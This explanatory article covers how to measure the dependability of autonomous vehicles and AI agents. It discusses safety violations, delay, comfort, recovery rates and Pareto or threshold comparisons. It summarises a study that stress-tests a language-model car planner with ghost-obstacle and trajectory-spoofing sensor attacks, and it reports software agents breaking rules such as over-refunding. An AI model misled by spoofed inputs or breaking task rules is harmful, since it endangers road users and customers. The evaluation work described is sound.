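# Dependability metrics for autonomous systems: combining safety violations, performance loss and recovery

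## Dependability and the quantities that measure it

Dependability is the degree to which people are justified in relying on the service a system delivers. The term comes from computer engineering, where it covers reliability, availability, safety and several other properties. Engineers now also apply it to machines that steer themselves, such as cars, drones and delivery robots. Testers measure it by running the machine many times, in simulation or on the road, and recording how often it breaks a safety rule or hits something, how much speed and comfort it loses under stress, and how often it gets out of danger. These quantities have different units, and improving one can worsen another, so engineers disagree about how to combine them. A self-driving car at an intersection is a convenient example because testers can observe all of these quantities within half a minute.

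*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability that go back to earlier work. The first is the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The second provides a test, which is whether a system avoids service failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". A service failure is any departure from correct service, so a car that takes far too long to cross an intersection has failed, though less severely than one that hits a cyclist. The test can be applied only after someone has set the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, for stated faults in a stated environment. Avižienis and colleagues thought that no consensus on measures had yet emerged, and they left the matter open.

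Reliability is continuity of correct service, availability is readiness for it, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A robotaxi parked in its depot with the motor off is perfectly safe but provides no service. If the same car is on the road and its software crashes ten times a day, taking ten seconds to restart each time while the car rolls to the kerb, its availability is decent, at about 99.9%. Its reliability is terrible, because it fails about every 2.4 hours. It is still safe if every restart ends harmlessly at the kerb.

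*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines measures for these attributes. Reliability is measured by the time to failure, availability by comparing periods of correct and incorrect service, and safety by the time to a catastrophic failure. The safety measure groups correct service and harmless failure into one safe state, which is why the parked car does so well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise count a failed train that comes to a halt as a safe failure. A car that halts in the middle of an intersection is less clearly safe, since something may drive into it. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, point out that a reliable system can also be unsafe, since its failures may be very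 rare but catastrophic.

### The controller, the monitor and the recovery action

Nobody understands the inner workings of a learned driving program well enough to vouch for it directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding it with simpler components. In the usual loop, sensors report the surroundings, the controller proposes an action, and a monitor predicts where that action would lead. If the predicted path brings the car too close to a pedestrian, for example, the monitor raises a flag and a recovery action, most simply an emergency stop, replaces the proposed one. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, and in either case the loop then repeats.

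In *DURA-CPS*, Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues (2025) built such a loop around a simulated car steered by a language model. The model picks manoeuvres such as "wait" or "yield", the monitor runs geometric checks on predicted paths, and the recovery action is emergency braking. The loop runs every 100 milliseconds of simulated time.

A monitor can raise a flag when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is. Both errors distort the counts that follow.

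### Flags, rule breaches and collisions

Writers use "safety violation" for three different events, so the term means little unless the reader knows which one they counted. A flag is a prediction, a rule breach is something the car did, such as running a red light or passing within two metres of a pedestrian when the rule demands more, and a collision is physical contact. Srinivasan and colleagues use the term for flags and treat the collisions in the simulator's log as a separate check.

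A monitor can also flag the same danger repeatedly. One that checks every 100 milliseconds can produce 300 flags in a thirty-second run, all about the same cyclist. Suppose one car triggers a single flag in each of ten runs, while another triggers twenty flags in one run and none in the other nine. The second car averages twice as many flags per run, but only 10% of its runs contain a flag, compared with 100% for the first. The share of runs with at least one flag is usually the better measure because successive flags rarely mark separate dangers, though it doesn't show how long the danger lasted.

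The choice of denominator in a failure rate matters as much as the choice of event. If two cars each have one collision in 100 kilometres, one averaging 50 km/h and the other 20 km/h, their collision rates per kilometre are equal. Per hour, the faster car has 0.5 collisions and the slower one 0.2, only because the slower car took five hours to cover the distance and the faster one took two. Time spent stationary in traffic without another collision also lowers a car's hourly rate.

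Rates per run have a different weakness, because they depend on what the testers put into a run. Ten staged conflicts at an intersection are far more dangerous than ten ordinary kilometres, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often such conflicts occur on real roads. Bloomfield and Rushby state their bounds per demand, meaning per occasion on which the system has to do its job, for instance no more than one failure in a million demands. A run of a fixed scenario is closer to a demand than to a kilometre of driving. Hardware engineers often quote "failures in time", conventionally failures per billion hours, and Jenihhin and colleagues warn that such a total makes sense only with an understanding of the risks behind the word "failure". Classifying failures involves judgement, and engineers have some room to argue that an event belongs in a milder class.

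### Clearance time and comfort

Clearance time is the number of seconds a car takes to get through the intersection, from a fixed entry line to a fixed exit line. An average of fifteen seconds is hard to interpret alone, so testers need a baseline. Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, simulated a car meeting a crossing pedestrian and compared its travel time with the time for the same route without the pedestrian:

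$$\Delta t = 100 \cdot \frac{t - t_b}{t_b}$$

where $t$ is the travel time with the pedestrian and $t_b$ the time without. Fifteen seconds against a baseline of twelve gives a 25% loss. This is a clean measure of performance degradation, because only the source of stress changes between the two runs.

Comfort is harder to measure consistently. A comfort violation occurs when acceleration (in m/s²) or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (in m/s³), exceeds a set limit. Testers may count the moments above the limit, or report the share of driving time spent above it or the share of runs with at least one such moment. All three measures depend on the limit, and published limits differ widely.

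Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues class braking of up to 0.89 m/s² as comfortable and anything beyond 1.89 m/s² as highly uncomfortable. *Development of Smartphone Application for Evaluation of Passenger Comfort* (2019) describes test drives in which five passengers marked the acceleration that made them uncomfortable. Their responses differed, and the developers set thresholds of 5 m/s² for speeding up and 0.75 m/s² for sideways acceleration. The 5 m/s² threshold is for speeding up rather than braking and comes from only five people, but that alone is unlikely to explain why it is more than five times the 0.89 m/s² limit for comfortable braking.

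Sources agree more on the thresholds for jerk than on what those thresholds mean. *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) treats jerk within ±1 m/s³ as comfortable for a passenger and within ±2 m/s³ as acceptable. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) uses the same two boundaries but labels everything beyond ±2 m/s³ "unsafe". A metric that adopts this label counts hard stops as safety violations, even when they save a life.

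The dispute is partly about whom the limits protect. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses three nested sets of limits from earlier research. The tightest comes from public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance; the middle one suits seated occupants; the widest reflects the extremes of observed human driving. The same manoeuvre can therefore violate the limits for a bus but not those for a car. Researchers also disagree about which quantity matters. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report an empirical study which found that acceleration is the main descriptor of discomfort, and that the models in ISO 2631, the usual standard for vibration and shock, may not describe comfort in vehicles well. That would make jerk less important than other researchers consider it.

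Jerk also has the technical problem that its computed value depends on the sampling interval, so a jerk limit means little unless that interval is stated. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compute jerk as the difference between successive accelerations divided by the time step, which is 0.1 seconds in their simulator. At that step, a change of 0.2 m/s² gives a jerk of 2 m/s³. Simulated braking that goes from 0 to 6 m/s² in a single step gives 60 m/s³, whereas the same stop sampled once a second gives 6 m/s³.

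*Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024), a study of vehicles driving in convoy, avoids thresholds by averaging squared acceleration and squared jerk and accumulating them over the trip. However, this can hide brief shocks. One second at 6 m/s² in a 20-second run adds as much to the total as a steady 1.34 m/s² throughout, though few passengers would find the two rides equally comfortable. Such measures also leave out fear, so a car that tailgates smoothly can still score well. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes work that traces discomfort to perceived outside risks, such as being too close to the car ahead, as well as to sharp braking.

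### Recovery success rate

The recovery success rate is the share of recoveries that achieve their aim, so it needs a stated aim and denominator. Srinivasan and colleagues define the aim as preventing a collision and the denominator as the number of times the monitor activates the brake. If the brake fires once in each of ten runs and nine of them end without a collision, the success rate is 90%.

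Suppose, though, that in seven of those nine runs nothing would have happened anyway. The brake then intervened needlessly seven times and averted two of the three real dangers it faced, or 67%. The second figure is close to what Avižienis and colleagues call coverage, the probability that a protective technique works, given that the error it should handle has occurred. Testers would like to know coverage, but it is much harder to measure, because the seven harmless cases look just like the two rescues unless testers can compare them with runs without the monitor.

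The recovery success rate and the brake's coverage both leave out dangers that the monitor missed. If an eleventh run ends in a collision without the monitor raising a flag, they stay at 90% and 67%, but the monitor and brake together have now averted two of four potential collisions.

### How the measures depend on one another

A single stop can change most of these quantities at once. Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a 120-metre route through the intersection, which takes twelve seconds at that speed. A pedestrian steps out, the monitor raises a flag, and the car brakes at 6 m/s². It stops within 8.3 metres, waits three seconds, and accelerates back to its old speed at 1.5 m/s². The manoeuvre adds about 7.2 seconds, so clearance time rises by 60%. The braking is more than three times the level that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues call highly uncomfortable. The log for this run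 therefore records a flag, no collision, a large delay, a comfort violation and a successful recovery. It would record the same results if the stop had been unnecessary because the pedestrian would have stepped back in time.

Capping the brake to reduce discomfort would be a mistake, because at 1.89 m/s² the same car needs about 26 metres to stop, and the pedestrian may be closer than that. The opposite mistake, ignoring discomfort, is easy to make in simulation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that learned driving programs avoid collisions by braking at the last second and steering hard, well outside the range of even aggressive human drivers. The programs get good safety figures because the simulator allows manoeuvres that no occupant would accept.

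### Runs without a clearance time

A run that ends in a collision has no clearance time, because the car never cleared the intersection. A run that ends at the time limit (a timeout) has none either, though the car would have taken longer than the limit if it cleared the intersection at all. Testers who average only the completed runs leave out the worst runs. Here are two invented cars with five runs each and a 60-second limit.

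| Run | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 s | 12 s |
| 2 | 14 s | 14 s |
| 3 | 16 s | 16 s |
| 4 | collision after 9 s | 20 s |
| 5 | timeout at 60 s | 28 s |
| Mean of completed runs | 14 s | 18 s |
| Cleared within 30 s | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Car B matches or beats car A in every run, and on the mean it looks four seconds slower.

Filling the gaps with invented values does not help much. Entering 9 seconds for the collision would give car A credit for crashing early. Entering the 60-second limit for both failed runs gives a mean of 32.4 seconds, but a 120-second limit would give 56.4, so the result depends mostly on the limit the testers chose. Statisticians call the timed-out value censored, meaning that it is known only to exceed 60 seconds. Some methods can use that partial information, but they do not help with the collision, which is a different outcome and not a slow crossing.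 Counting failed runs as slower than any completed run correctly gives both cars a median of 16 seconds, but this does not show the difference between them. The share of runs cleared within a fixed time is cruder than a mean, but every run has a value for it, and here it puts the cars in the right order.

The same gap in the data can make effective braking look like a loss of performance. If a recovery action turned car A's collision in run 4 into a 24-second crossing, the mean time of its completed runs, which excluded run 4 before, would rise from 14 seconds to 16.5.

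## The ninety-run intersection study

Srinivasan and colleagues' study provides real data on most of these quantities. They put a language model in charge of a simulated car and sent it through an intersection 90 times, 15 times in each of six scenarios. They presented the work in June 2025 at a workshop in Naples on verifying cyber-physical systems (the "CPS" in DURA-CPS), which are software-controlled machines. The eight-page paper, published in the proceedings by IEEE (2025), is mostly about the testing framework and uses the car as a demonstration, which probably explains some of the gaps in the data.

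### A deliberately weak driver

The planner, which decides what the car does next, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 11B, a model with 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), lists it as the smaller of two "small and medium-sized vision LLMs", the larger of which has 90 billion parameters. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the 11B model because it drives poorly. This makes sense in a test of a framework, since a monitor and an emergency brake have little to do when the driver is good. But it means that the collision figures describe one small model from 2024 and are very weak evidence about today's systems.

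Models trained specifically for driving have since done much better in other tests. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that plans a path in 48 milliseconds and scores 91 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in the same simulator. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes out its reasoning, takes 99 milliseconds per decision, and has driven a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention. These tests used different routes and scoring from the ninety runs, so their results can't show how much safer the newer models would be at this intersection.

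Even results for the same base model are hard to compare. Patapati and Srinivasan (2025), in *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving*, fine-tuned the upper layers of Llama 3.2 11B and reported a collision rate of 1.2%, against 8.9% in the ninety runs. This difference does not show that better training cut collisions by a factor of seven, because they tested on data from recorded drives rather than staged conflicts at an intersection, and their "collision rate" also counts episodes in which the car broke a traffic rule without touching anything.

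### The six roles and the 100-millisecond cycle

The runs took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The planner receives most of its information as text: lists of nearby objects from the laser scanner and the radar, the car's speed and acceleration, the points it should drive through next, and the state of the traffic lights. It also receives two images, one from a front camera and one showing the intersection from outside the car. A real car has no outside view and usually has to work out the colour of the light from its own camera. The study therefore tests the model's decisions much more than its perception.

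Srinivasan and colleagues divide the work among six roles. The Generator is the planner, and the SafetyMonitor is the monitor. The RecoveryPlanner is a fixed rule that applies the emergency brake at every flag. The PerformanceOracle tracks clearance time and comfort. The SecurityAssessor chooses an attack on the car's sensor data, and the FaultInjector carries it out. A separate component, DependabilityMetrics, logs the results.

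The cycle repeats every 100 milliseconds of simulated time, however long the model takes to respond. In synchronous mode, which CARLA's *Foundations* recommends for slow programs, the simulator advances only when the controlling program triggers the next step, so the traffic stands still while the model computes. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this would be impossible in a test on a real road.

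The planner's computing time therefore doesn't affect the results, though it could matter a great deal on a road. *SWIFT* (2026) reports an experiment in which a different driving program attempted 660 runs in CARLA at each of several delays, with the car following its previous command until the next one took effect. The program succeeded in 372 runs with no delay, 344 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 110 at 500 milliseconds and 6 at one second. A longer delay also meant fewer decisions, so the decline reflects both effects. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers ten metres in a one-second delay, which is more than the 8.3 metres it needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

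Using a stronger general-purpose model would not remove this problem. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several such models drove a real Toyota Corolla. The car kept moving while they computed, as long as a command was still running. The median time before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. The planner in the ninety runs can revise its decision 49 times in 4.9 seconds of simulated time.

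### The scenarios and the false sensor data

Four of the six scenarios use unaltered sensor data: a nominal crossing, a congested intersection, traffic whose path conflicts with the car's, and a pedestrian crossing. The other two use fault injection.

In the ghost-obstacle attack, the FaultInjector adds a nonexistent object to the sensor data. Although the camera images show no obstacle, the model consistently reacted to the ghost, often by proposing to brake at once. The trajectory-spoofing attack falsifies data about other vehicles' motion to make them appear to be driving aggressively. The model usually responded by yielding or waiting much longer than necessary.

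| Scenario | Runs with at least one flag | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 15 (0.0%) |
| Congested | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Conflicting traffic | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| Ghost obstacle | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Trajectory spoofing | 9 of 15 (60.0%) | 3 of 15 (20.0%) |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 of 15 (26.7%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
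| All scenarios | 35 of 90 (38.9%) | 8 of 90 (8.9%) |

The ghost obstacle scenario had the most flagged runs, 13, but only one of its runs ended in a collision, the same number as in the congestion and pedestrian crossing scenarios. Trajectory spoofing had the most collisions. Reporting flags as "safety violations" would therefore lead engineers to work on ghost obstacles first, even though collision counts would give priority to spoofing. With counts this small, however, the confidence intervals are wide, and one more collision raises a scenario's rate by 6.7 percentage points.

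Ghost obstacles produced a large number of flags because they often led the model to propose sudden braking or swerving, and the monitor often flagged the braking as too abrupt. The framework responded to every flag with the emergency brake. In some of these runs, it must therefore have braked hard because the model had proposed braking too hard, even though there was no obstacle. Such a run appears in the table as a flag without a collision, just like a run in which the brake saved a pedestrian.

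In three of the 15 spoofing runs, the car found no gap it classified as safe and stayed put until the simulation timed out, which Srinivasan and colleagues call gridlock. Hesitation also sometimes led to conflicts with other traffic later in the run. If the three gridlocked runs are separate from the three that ended in collisions, which seems likely, the car failed to cross safely in six of 15 runs. Adding the gridlocked runs to the collisions in all scenarios then gives 11 failures in 90 runs, or 12%. This is closer to a count of service failures than the 8.9% collision rate.

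The overall percentages also depend on the mix of scenarios. Thirty of the 90 runs involved an attack, and they account for 22 of the 35 flagged runs and four of the eight collisions. Without them, the collision rate falls from 8.9% to 6.7% (four in 60). Neither rate is an estimate of how often the car would collide in ordinary driving.

### Clearance time and comfort

Srinivasan and colleagues plot the average clearance time for each scenario and describe the pattern in words. Congestion and conflicting traffic increased clearance time. Ghost obstacles sometimes increased it, because the car had to recover from sharp braking. Spoofing increased it considerably, because the car waited for vehicles that only appeared to be driving aggressively.

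The error bars on these averages show the standard deviation over 15 runs. But under spoofing, as many as six of the 15 runs may have no clearance time, because of gridlock or a collision. If so, either another value, such as the time limit, replaced the missing times, or the average covers fewer than 15 runs.

The findings on comfort are only qualitative. Violations of the acceleration and jerk limits were most frequent during emergency braking and in reactions to ghost obstacles. The emergency brake therefore protected the car but was also a main source of discomfort. Without counts, readers can't calculate how many comfort violations occurred for each collision the brake prevented, which makes it hard to judge whether a gentler brake would be worth trying.

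### What the study leaves out

The framework logs flags, collisions, clearance times and comfort violations, but Srinivasan and colleagues don't combine them into an overall score or set a limit for what would make the car acceptable. To judge whether the ghost-obstacle runs went better or worse than the spoofing runs, readers have to decide how to weigh one collision and a lot of hard braking against three collisions and three gridlocks.

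The table also has no column for rule breaches, so if the car ran a red light but hit nothing, the run would show no problem unless the monitor flagged it. All collisions count equally, although CARLA's *Sensors reference* shows that the simulator's collision detector can record what the car hit and the impulse of the impact. Testers could use that information to separate a scraped bumper from a serious side impact.

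The most important omission is the recovery success rate, which Srinivasan and colleagues define but give no number for. They report instead, based on manual inspection of near misses, that the brake prevented a collision in cases where one would probably have occurred otherwise. This is weak evidence because near misses by definition end without contact, so the brake's failures are among the collisions. Inspecting near misses can suggest that the brake helped in those runs, but it cannot show how often the brake works.

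Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to complicated side impacts and to situations that developed too fast for braking to be enough. Stopping may even make things worse for a car that is about to be hit from the side. Their conclusion that the car needs better recovery actions than simple braking seems right.

### What the table allows

The table allows a rough estimate, which Srinivasan and colleagues do not make, of how often flagged runs ended without a collision. There were 35 flagged runs and eight collisions. If every collision happened in a flagged run, 27 of the 35 flagged runs (77%) ended without one. The ghost-obstacle scenario raises this figure because the obstacle was never real and 12 of the 13 flagged runs ended without a collision. Without that scenario, the figure is 15 of 22 (68%), and without the spoofing runs as well, it is 9 of 13 (69%).

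The 77% is not the brake's success rate, partly because it assumes that all eight collisions happened in flagged runs. The table gives separate totals for flags and collisions and does not show which runs had both. From the totals alone, all eight collisions could have happened in unflagged runs, but the text mentions "cases" in which the car collided despite a flag, which suggests at least two. The share of flagged runs that ended without a collision therefore lies between 27 of 35 (77%) and 33 of 35 (94%).

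The higher figure would not mean the system was safer. If only two of the eight collisions happened in flagged runs, the monitor missed the other six, and the brake looks good only because it wasn't triggered in those runs. If all eight happened in flagged runs, the monitor caught every run that ended badly and the brake failed in eight of them. The table fits both cases, but an engineer would fix the monitor in the first and the brake in the second.

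The calculation above also uses the wrong unit. Srinivasan and colleagues define the recovery success rate over activations of the brake, but the table counts runs. If the brake fires five times in one run and prevents four collisions but not the fifth, the success rate for that run is 80% by their definition, while the calculation treats the whole run as a failure.

The 27 runs also include needless interventions, especially among those with a ghost obstacle. Their number is unknown because the study includes no runs with the brake switched off. Testers could use CARLA to stage the same situations with and without the brake, which is the idea behind counterfactual tests of recovery.

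Finally, the calculation counts gridlock as a success. The three gridlocked runs presumably ended without a collision, so any that were flagged are among the 27. If all three were flagged, only 24 of the 35 flagged runs (69%) ended with neither a collision nor gridlock.

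## The case for separate measures, with safety as a limit

Srinivasan and colleagues left readers to weigh three collisions against three gridlocks. One view holds that they were right, and that testers should publish each measure separately instead of merging them into a score.

The main argument for separate measures is that a combined average can obscure rare, severe harm. Suppose a car completes 999 runs without incident and kills a pedestrian in the thousandth. If a clean run scores 1 and a death scores 0, the car averages 0.999. A second car that never hits anything, but brakes too hard in one run in fifty and loses 0.05 each time, also averages 0.999. A heavier penalty for the death would give the first car a lower score, but someone would have to choose the size of that penalty.

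People will disagree about that choice, and about the less important ones. A commuter who is late for work may accept sharper braking for a faster crossing, while a passenger with a bad back may not. If testers publish clearance time and comfort separately, each person can decide how to weigh them, but if testers merge them into one score, they make that decision for everyone.

### Controllers A and B

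The choice can be awkward, as a hypothetical example with two controllers shows. Each controller drives the same car through the same intersection 15 times, with a time limit of 60 seconds.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Runs gridlocked until the timeout | 0 of 15 (0%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Completed crossings | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
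| Clearance time of each completed crossing | 12 s | 24 s |
| Runs with a comfort violation | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

A had comfort violations in three runs, including both of its collision runs, so only one of its 13 completed crossings was uncomfortable. B had comfort violations in six runs, all of them completed crossings, so half of its completed crossings were uncomfortable.

A is faster and smoother than B and gets across more often, but it collides twice. A tester who counts every failure to cross equally finds two failures for A and three for B, and so prefers A despite its collisions.

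### Pareto dominance

Some comparisons need no weights at all. If every measure $m_i$ is written so that lower is better, controller $x$ Pareto-dominates controller $y$ when

$$m_i(x) \le m_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad m_i(x) < m_i(y) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

In words, $x$ is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has fewer collisions and A does better on all the other measures.

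We can add a controller C, with no collisions, 14 crossings of 20 seconds, one gridlocked run and five runs with comfort violations. C dominates B, so anyone who wants fewer collisions, fewer gridlocks, shorter crossings and a smoother ride should prefer C to B, however much they care about each. C does not dominate A, because A is faster. A and C form the Pareto frontier, the set of controllers that no other controller dominates, so the choice is between those two.

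Researchers who test AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, also use Pareto frontiers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine benchmarks and presents these frontiers, whereas most leaderboards focus on accuracy.

### Separate measures in practice

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned driving program with a simple safety layer that brakes when the program misses an obstacle. The older version of this layer, Perception Simplex, may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. The new version uses the program's lane detection to tell the lanes apart, and usually only releases the throttle when the obstacle is not in the car's path.

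They report three measures and do not combine them. For $N$ runs, let $c(\tau)$ be the number of collisions in run $\tau$, $t(\tau)$ its duration, and $s(\tau)$ equal to 1 if the car completed the route and 0 if it did not. The averages are then

$$\text{collision rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\tau c(\tau), \qquad \text{route completion rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\tau s(\tau),$$

$$\text{time to completion} = \frac{\sum_\tau s(\tau)\,t(\tau)}{\sum_\tau s(\tau)}.$$

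The tests took place in CARLA with stationary obstacles and no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, Bansal and colleagues recorded the program's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Obstacle in the next lane: time to completion |
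|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving program alone | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0.0 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.0 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

Synergistic Simplex dominates the older layer because it ties when the obstacle is in the car's lane and does better when the obstacle is in the next lane. It does not dominate the unprotected program, which crashed in every run of the first experiment but was faster and completed every route in the second. Averaged over both experiments, the unprotected program completed 50% of its routes and Synergistic Simplex 35%. A tester who looked only at speed and completion would therefore choose the unprotected program, even though it hit every obstacle in its path.

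The times are less reliable than the other columns. They cover only completed routes, so the 15.30 seconds for Perception Simplex come from a single run, and its 0.16-second deficit is not meaningful. The zeros for completion with an obstacle in the lane are partly an artefact of the simulator, which ended a run once emergency braking had stopped the car. In a different simulator, where the safety layer could alert a route planner to the obstacle early enough to steer around it, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

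Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, had earlier used three similar measures for drones and ground rovers under attack, for instance from false GPS signals. When a detector reports an attack, SpecGuard takes over the controls and tries to finish the mission within twelve rules, such as keeping more than five metres from obstacles. The measures are

$$\text{rule violation rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{observed rule breaches}}{\text{intended rule breaches}},$$

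$$\text{recovery success rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{successful recoveries}}{\text{missions under attack}},$$

$$\text{mission delay} = 100 \cdot \frac{T_{SG} - T_{GT}}{T_b}.$$

An intended breach is one the attacker aims to cause. A recovery succeeds if the vehicle gets within five metres of its final waypoint, and fails if it crashes or stalls. $T_{SG}$ is the mission time under attack, $T_{GT}$ is the time for the same route without an attack, and $T_b$ is the midpoint between the shortest and longest attack-free times.

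Against attacks that made no attempt at stealth, SpecGuard had a rule violation rate of 13.5% and a recovery success rate of 92.1%, about twice that of the two best earlier methods (about 46%). The success rate counts a stall and a crash alike, but Dash and colleagues also looked at how the failures ended. Collisions made up 81% of the failed recoveries by the two earlier methods, or roughly 44% of all their missions (81% of the 54% that failed). None of SpecGuard's failed recoveries were collisions. The delay was modest, between 3.2% and 6.9% for attacks on most sensors.

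Dash and colleagues still had to combine all twelve rules into one number to train SpecGuard, because reinforcement learning maximises a single reward. They kept the measures separate only when evaluating the result.

### Recovery speed and durability

A recovery can itself have two measures that pull in different directions. A car may get back to a safe distance from a cyclist at once and lose it again two seconds later, or take longer and then keep it. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-Based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. If $\varphi$ is a requirement, such as "the car is at least two metres from everyone", their resilience specification is

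$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) = \neg\varphi \; U_{[0,\alpha]} \; G_{[0,\beta)}\, \varphi.$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", $U$ "until" and $G$ "always". The formula requires the car to restore $\varphi$ within time $\alpha$ after a breach and then keep it true for at least time $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues also measure by how much a run meets or misses each time limit, and they keep the two margins as a pair. Suppose a car must restore its distance within $\alpha$ = 3 seconds and then hold it for at least $\beta$ = 10 seconds. A car that restores its distance after one second and holds it for 12 has margins of +2 and +2. Another car that takes two and a half seconds but holds its distance for 20 has margins of +0.5 and +10. Neither result dominates, because the first car recovers faster but the second holds its distance longer. When a specification combines several such requirements, its value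 can be a set of pairs, none of which dominates another.

Adding the margins would favour the second car, because 10.5 is more than 4, but this assumes that a second of faster recovery is worth exactly a second of durability. There is no obvious reason to assume that, and a second saved while a cyclist is half a metre from the bumper is probably worth much more.

### Safety as a limit

Leaving the choice between A and B entirely to the buyer is hard to defend. Delay and discomfort mainly affect the people in the car, but a collision can injure a pedestrian who had no say in which controller the buyer picked. The stricter form of this view therefore sets a safety limit that every controller must meet and lets the buyer weigh only the other measures against each other.

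Testers can treat safety as a limit by rejecting every controller whose collision rate is above a set threshold and comparing the rest on speed and comfort. They can also compare controllers on collision rate first and use the other measures only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

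With a limit of one collision in 20 runs, A fails and B passes, although with so few runs the difference between them may be due to chance. The lexicographic order also puts B first. If the testers also require a controller to complete 90% of its runs, both fail. This is an advantage of thresholds over rankings, which always produce a winner, even when none of the candidates should be on the road.

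### A reliability score without safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent example of this approach, though it covers software agents rather than cars. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with 26 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

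The study uses twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use about the same amount of resources. Robustness is accuracy under stress divided by normal accuracy, much like comparing clearance time with a baseline. The stresses are tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

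The fourth group, safety, has two metrics. $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, for instance by refunding too much money. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the breaches that do occur, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. A language model acts as the judge of both, which Rabanser and colleagues count among the study's limitations. The safety score is

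$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{breach}) \cdot E[\text{severity} \mid \text{breach}] = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}),$$

and the overall reliability score leaves it out:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{Con}} + R_{\text{Pred}} + R_{\text{Rob}}\right).$$

Their reason is that serious harm is a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well on average, so they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before using an agent outside a trial.

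Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. The newest models broke far fewer rules. Severe breaches were rare, so they would barely affect an average despite the harm they cause.

Averaging safety with the other measures would hide large differences in how often agents break rules. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents in tenth and eleventh place both have an overall reliability of 0.76, but one broke a rule in 16% of tasks and the other in 3%. Adding safety to the average as a fourth equal part would give them 0.80 and 0.82, a gap few buyers would notice.

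Those breach rates are averages over the two benchmarks. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA alone, every agent follows the rules in at least 98% of tasks. If the tracker gives both benchmarks equal weight, the agent with the 16% overall breach rate must have broken a rule in about 30% of its customer-service tasks, which matters to anyone planning to let it issue refunds.

The GAIA results also show why reliability should be reported alongside accuracy, since an agent that fails the same way every time is very consistent. The agents in fourth and fifth place both score 0.82 for reliability, but the fourth answers 76.2% of the questions correctly and the fifth only 25.7%.

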